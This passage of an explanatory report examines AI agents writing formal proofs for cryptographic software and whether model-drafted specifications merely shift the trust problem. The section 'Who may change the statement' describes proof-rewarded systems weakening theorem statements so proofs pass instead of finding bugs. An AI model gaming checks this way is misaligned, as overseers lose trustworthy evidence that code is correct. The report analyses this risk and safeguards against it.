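According to Infobae, the project cost Signal nothing, and Google declined to tell Wired how much it spent. The only measure of effort is therefore the four weeks of calendar time the project took, which isn't enough to determine whether an ordinary company could afford the same work. Chaudhuri said there is "a long distance to go" before the approach can scale to all software, The Indian Express reports in *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption*.

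### Working from a published standard

Other projects fall between inheriting a formal specification and writing one from security goals. A cipher standard usually describes the computation step by step, so the main task is translating it into a formal language. In their second experiment, Sun and colleagues verified a previously unverified implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher. People first wrote a formal specification from the published standard, RFC 8439, and CryptoProver then supplied the proofs. The proofs cover the portable version of the code but not the faster versions that use special processor instructions.

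In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) verified parts of SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. AI agents wrote the proofs on their own, working from Aeneas's translation of the Rust code. The agents also helped formalize the standards and the special processor instructions, but Ho and colleagues say this formalization still needs expert design and review.

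The SymCrypt proofs cover 16,700 lines of Rust, about twice the size of seL4's C code in 2009. They show that the code is memory-safe, never stops with a runtime error and computes the right results. Together with the Signal and Curve25519-dalek projects, they give much stronger evidence than the benchmarks did that agents can find proofs for production software, including the invariants those proofs need.

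Cryptographic code is an easy case for invariants, though, because most of its functions compute a result from their inputs and keep no state between calls. A kernel like seL4, with its many interrelated invariants, would be a harder test.

Slides from Lean give people's working time on a project outside cryptography. With AI help, the borrow checker of the Move programming language was ready in Lean after 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. This four- to fivefold saving is far smaller than CryptoProver's headline figure, perhaps because a proof about a whole language also requires people to settle on a formal model of the language. Nobody did the same work without AI, so the saving is only an estimate.

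### The projects compared

| Project | What existed at the start | What agents did | What people did | Reported time or size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old SPARK proof | Full specification and much of the reasoning | Worked on repairing the proof | Agreed on a strategy | Several days expected by hand |
| Curve25519-dalek | Public contracts, definitions, trusted facts | Wrote intermediate specifications and proofs | Built the system and its checks; audited an early version | 11.4 hours (first proof: five months, three people) |
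| ChaCha20 | Published standard | Wrote the proofs | Wrote the formal specification | Portable version only |
| SymCrypt | Published standards | Wrote the proofs; helped formalize the standards | Designed and reviewed the formal standards | 16,700 lines of Rust, 237,000 of Lean |
| Signal's protocol | Security goals, published analyses, some earlier verification | Found the proofs; helped write specifications; flagged text for review | Guided and reviewed the specifications; read the flagged text | Four weeks; 6.5 million lines of Lean |

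Agents did most or all of the proof work in every project, while people did more specification work in the projects nearer the bottom of the table. This fits the argument that specification is the remaining cost once proofs are automated. But four of the five projects are cryptographic, and Dodds lists cryptographic libraries among the systems that people can specify well. Software with no standard and no published analysis would probably need more specification work than Signal did, and none of these projects measures how much more.

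The people reporting these successes mostly built the tools, and AdaCore and Google both have a commercial interest in the subject. The field is also small. According to the slides from Lean, Chaudhuri and Kohli of DeepMind sit on the steering committee of CSLib, a shared Lean library, with de Moura of Lean and Clark Barrett, who worked on CryptoProver. Teams whose agents failed have less reason to publish, so these cases can't be used to estimate a success rate. The early CryptoProver run is a useful exception, because it would have looked like a 97 per cent success without the audit.

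Outsiders can check some of the claims because DeepMind has released its specifications and proofs. Anyone with enough computing power can run Lean on them, and cryptographers can read the 26,000 trusted lines and judge whether they describe a secure messenger. But outsiders can't check how much effort each task took without a record like the seL4 team's week-by-week count, kept separately for writing specifications, reviewing them and supervising the agents, and few projects publish one.

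## Whether machine-drafted specifications only move the trust problem

In all the projects just compared, people either inherited a specification or had a hand in the new one. A team in a hurry could leave people out and have one model draft the specification, write the code and find the proof. Critics object that this only moves the problem of trust somewhere else. Their argument runs like this:

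1. Once code has a proof, people no longer have to trust the code, only the specification.
2. If a model wrote the specification, people have to trust the model or whoever reviewed its draft.
3. No checker can compare a specification with what somebody intended.
4. So the problem has moved and is as big as before.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because moving the trust problem from the code to the specification reduces it if the specification is easier to judge. The premises also need some correction.

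### What people trust after a proof

The first premise assumes that the specification requires something. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier method in which a model solves small programming tasks in Dafny and a tool then translates the result into Python. On one benchmark, Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote, but 94.7 per cent of the accepted programs had no postcondition. The expected answers were in test statements, which Dafny assumes to be true during verification and checks only when the program runs. For those programs, Dafny had therefore confirmed properties such as termination, but not that the answers were right.

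Only 1.9 per cent of the accepted programs had a postcondition that used a definition from the specification file. Vempaty and colleagues warn that this measure also excludes good postconditions that don't use such a definition, so the 5.3 per cent with any postcondition is probably the fairer figure. They blame the habit of reporting a single "verified" score, not the method.

The first premise also assumes that the proof is about the actual program. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a model-written TLA+ description of ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates groups of computers. The description kept old votes in a set, whereas the real code overwrites them. A valid proof about that description could therefore still be wrong about ZooKeeper. Tolmach and Klaus prefer mechanical translation, because correcting one faulty rule corrects the description of every program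 the tool translates. A lighter check is to run the description and the program on the same generated inputs and compare the results.

Even with a mechanical translator, people have to trust a formal account of the programming language. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* criticizes the dozens of incompatible accounts of C, computer memory and concurrency.

The second premise leaves out the possibility of taking the specification from something people wrote earlier for another purpose. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem that did this for 123 open-source libraries. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, Claude turned the libraries' existing fuzz tests into specifications and proved that 239 entry points don't crash under stated conditions. A fuzz test calls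 a function with many generated inputs and checks for failures. The test already specifies which function to call and how, and "doesn't crash" means much the same for every library, so there is little for a model to misread.

The proofs total about 180 million lines and cover the compiled machine code, so nobody has to trust a compiler. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, welcomes this but points out that people still have to trust large formal descriptions of the processor and of how Linux runs a program. All 123 libraries share those descriptions, so one careful check of them benefits every library. The proofs don't show that any library gives correct answers.

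### When code and specification share a misreading

The third premise is true, but how much it matters depends on whether the code and the specification go wrong together. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model misreads 10 per cent of requirements when it writes code and 10 per cent when it writes specifications. Suppose also that each requirement can be misread in only one way, and that the prover always finds a proof if there is one. For 1,000 requirements, the results would be:

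| | Drafted independently | Drafted from one shared reading |
|---|---|---|
| Both right, proof succeeds | 810 | 900 |
| One right and one wrong, proof fails | 180 | 0 |
| Both wrong, proof succeeds | 10 | 100 |

If two drafts are independent and each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, both are wrong in 1 per cent of cases (0.1 × 0.1). Exactly one is wrong in 18 per cent (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), and those cases show up as failed proofs. If the drafts share a reading, both are wrong in 10 per cent of cases, and the proofs still pass. The proof might still catch slips such as an index out of range, but not misreadings.

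Most real cases probably lie in between. Let p be the share of requirements that each draft misreads, and let c be the chance that the specification is wrong when the code is. Then

wrong programs that pass = p × c

failed proofs = 2p × (1 − c)

If c is one half, 5 per cent of the programs are wrong and pass, and 10 per cent of the proofs fail.

Independent drafts reduce the number of wrong programs only if somebody settles each of the 180 failed proofs by going back to the requirement. The code is wrong in 90 of them, and the specification is wrong in the other 90. An agent that always changed the specification to match the code would let 90 more wrong programs through, for a total of 100. Always changing the code to match the specification would also give 100 wrong programs, and choosing by coin toss would give 100 on average. The person who goes back to the requirement has 180 cases to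 look at instead of 1,000.

The error in this example is easier to detect than a missing clause would be. Correct code still satisfies a specification that omits a clause, so the proof succeeds without revealing the omission.

### How often the errors coincide

Nobody seems to have directly measured how often a model misreads a requirement the same way in both the code and the specification. To test this, researchers could take requirements whose meaning is settled, have a model draft the code and specifications in separate sessions, and count the misreadings that appear in both.

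The closest evidence is Wang and colleagues' study of contest programs. When models had both the requirement and the code, the verifier accepted 6.8 per cent of the faulty programs and only 18.5 per cent of the correct ones. At those rates, if half of the programs submitted were faulty, about 27 per cent of those accepted would be faulty.

People wrote these programs, so the study measures how much faulty code misleads a model, not how often a model repeats its own misreading. Wang and colleagues tried withholding the code until the model had worked out the conditions from the requirement alone, but neither this nor other elaborate prompting fully solved the problem.

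HoarePrompt, a method in which a model reasons about the program in ordinary language and proves nothing, was better than the formal specifications at predicting whether a program met its requirement. But the comparison counted every failed proof as "incorrect", so weak proof search also lowered the specifications' score. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the specifications were worse than informal reasoning.

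The system built by Vempaty and colleagues comes closer to having a single model do everything. Separate agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 write the specification and the code, and a tool translates the verified result into Rust. Every program the system accepts has a proof that refers to the specification and has passed the examples in the problem description. Even so, 11.48 per cent of these programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.82 per cent on another.

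Some of those failures may come from shared misreadings and others from specifications that were too weak, and Vempaty and colleagues caution that a failed test doesn't identify the cause. To estimate c, they would also need to know how many programs were wrong before the proofs filtered any out. But the results show that using separate agents is not enough to make a proof a reliable sign that the program does what people asked for.

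Two drafts by the same model are unlikely to be independent, since they come from the same training. Using a different model for each draft should help, but both drafts would still be based on the same sentence. If the shop's delivery rule were written as "orders over 50 euros", two unrelated models would probably both exclude an order of exactly 50 euros, even if the manager meant to include it.

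Another model's judgment of the result is no substitute for a checker. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025) found that models often rejected correct code as not meeting its description. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of Verus specifications in which model judges made the opposite error, missing a quarter of the faulty ones.

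### What makes a specification easier to trust

A specification is usually shorter than the code. In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) bases an argument for human oversight of AI on this, using Fermat's Last Theorem as his example. The proof is long and beyond most readers, but the statement is short, so a person can let Lean check the proof and confirm only that the Lean statement is the theorem people meant. Miranda doesn't think confirming this is trivial, and he calls a wrong statement with a valid proof "worse than no proof at all".

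For a theorem, the right comparison is between the length of the statement and the length of the proof. For a program, the specification also has to be easier to review than the code, because most teams now review the code. When both were written in Isabelle's notation, seL4's abstract specification was a third as long as its C code. A program full of prices and business rules may have a specification as long as its code, in which case reviewing the specification saves no work.

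Miranda expects that most of what people care about, even love, can be expressed in mathematics. Keles thinks that correctness is harder to define the closer software is to its users. He compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat, for which there are guidelines and tastes but no formula. The failed attempt to specify the PDF format supports Keles's view.

People can also test and query a specification, using Clover and the other aids described earlier. Tolmach and Klaus show why this is necessary with an example from the benchmark FaithformBench. A model had to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the condition is never met and the false claim can be proved.

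A vacuity check would catch this, but a reader might miss it because "natural number" looks harmless. All the specially trained translators in the study made silent changes like this, and the ones that were best at translating true statements made them most often. A team that chose its translator by its score on true statements could therefore end up with the worst one for detecting errors. All such tests still depend on somebody knowing the right answer.

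Another advantage is that a specification can stay the same while the code changes. According to slides from Lean, "proofs adapt to rewrites", and in Anthropic's project Claude fixed bugs it found and then produced new proofs for the corrected libraries. Suppose the specification takes 10 hours to read, and so does each version of the code. Over 20 rewrites, people would spend 10 hours reading the specification or 200 reading the code. The saving disappears if each rewrite adds a feature, because the specification then changes too. A mistake in the specification would also carry over to all 20 versions, each with a valid proof.

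Reviewers can focus on the places where independent drafts disagree. A team has to keep the drafts separate for this to work, for example by having one model write the specification from the requirement before another writes any code. But if the models all misread a sentence in the same way, comparing their drafts won't reveal the mistake, so a person who knows what the system is for still has to check some of the cases where every draft agrees.

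### Who may change the statement

A system rewarded for finished proofs may come to favour statements that are easier to prove. Tolmach and Klaus point out that such a system has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training reinforces whatever gets a proof accepted.

Models sometimes prove more than a flawed specification requires. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes the verification of VEIL, a cryptographic protocol. Mistakes in the trusted definitions had made some theorems weaker than the claims in the protocol's paper, but Claude proved the stronger versions. This is encouraging, but it is one company's account of one project, and teams can't rely on models to do this.

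It is safer to keep the statements where the prover can't edit them, as Lean's comparator does. If a proof fails because the statement is wrong, the agent can propose a change, which someone outside the loop has to accept or reject. This prevents the agent from weakening a statement later, but a statement may be too weak from the start, so people also need to approve the statements before proof search begins. How the statements are presented to reviewers seems to matter too, since Succinct's team found most of the problems in its trusted definitions only after building a tool that made the definitions easier to review.

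### False security, and the case for testing

June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on seL4 and now lead the verification company Proofcraft, warn that automating specifications with AI may give developers a false sense of security, according to an Inc. Russia article about the start-up &Truth. The start-up raised $70 million in October 2026 to automate formal verification (Kim, 2026, *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*).

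Inc. Russia gives only their conclusion, but an invented example shows how false security could do harm. Suppose code and specification come from the same reading of the requirements, and 100 of 1,000 programs are wrong but have valid proofs. Tests written by people who know the requirements would catch half of those, so a team that keeps testing releases 50 wrong programs. If the team stops testing because it trusts the proofs, it releases all 100, and users are worse off than they would have been without the proofs.

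Before there were AI provers, Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, asked what value proofs about secure software deliver to end-users, and with what side effects. AI makes the question more pressing because far more teams can now obtain a proof. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had AI agents write and verify security software in SPARK, including an implementation of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. According to an online summary of the paper, the software is 77,700 lines long, 49,280 proof obligations were settled, and the work took 20 to 40 times less supervision than verifying by hand would have. The proofs still missed several critical defects.

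Some people conclude that testing deserves more of the effort. Will Wilson runs Antithesis, a software testing company. Inc. Russia reports that his company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and that its own tests then found more defects in the verified code. He also notes that a proof does not protect against failing hardware or user mistakes. He has a commercial interest in that view, but his experience fits what Fonseca and colleagues found in verified distributed systems.

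Keles believes people who say they have found a bug more readily than people who say they have verified a system. Anyone can check a bug report by running the program on the input that supposedly produces a wrong result, whereas a proof covers every input, and a mistake in any definition can undermine it. He is still very optimistic about formal verification. He wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead state which properties they proved and what they had to trust.

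The skill of the person using the model also matters. Wayne once called AI a "force multiplier" for people who write specifications, but he had experts like himself in mind. In *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, he reports that 4 per cent of the TLA+ specifications on GitHub now contain the word "Claude", and that beginners who rely on it get poor results. Tweag (2026) describes a small experiment by a specialist in formal proof. He found machine-made proofs very promising but doubted that generating code from a tight specification is a good or efficient way to program.

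Kleppmann calls the loss of subtleties in translation "a manageable risk" but doesn't explain how to manage it, and later evidence suggests that managing it takes deliberate effort. The risk looks manageable if a team drafts the code and specification separately, has people who know the requirement settle any disagreements between them, and prevents the prover from changing the approved statements.

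### When moving the problem is a gain

The gain is clearest for properties such as freedom from crashes, which mean nearly the same thing for every program. People can agree on the statement once, and it hardly matters whether a model copied it out. A short contract for one function is also a good candidate if somebody who knows the rule answers a few questions about edge cases. Signal's protocol needed a far longer specification, but experts reviewed it, and reading 26,000 lines is far less work than reading millions of lines of proof.

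If one model writes the specification, code and proof from a single reading of the requirements, and nobody clarifies what was meant, the proof does not protect against misreadings. It shows that the code matches the model's specification, which is useful if coding errors are the main concern but does not justify dropping the tests.
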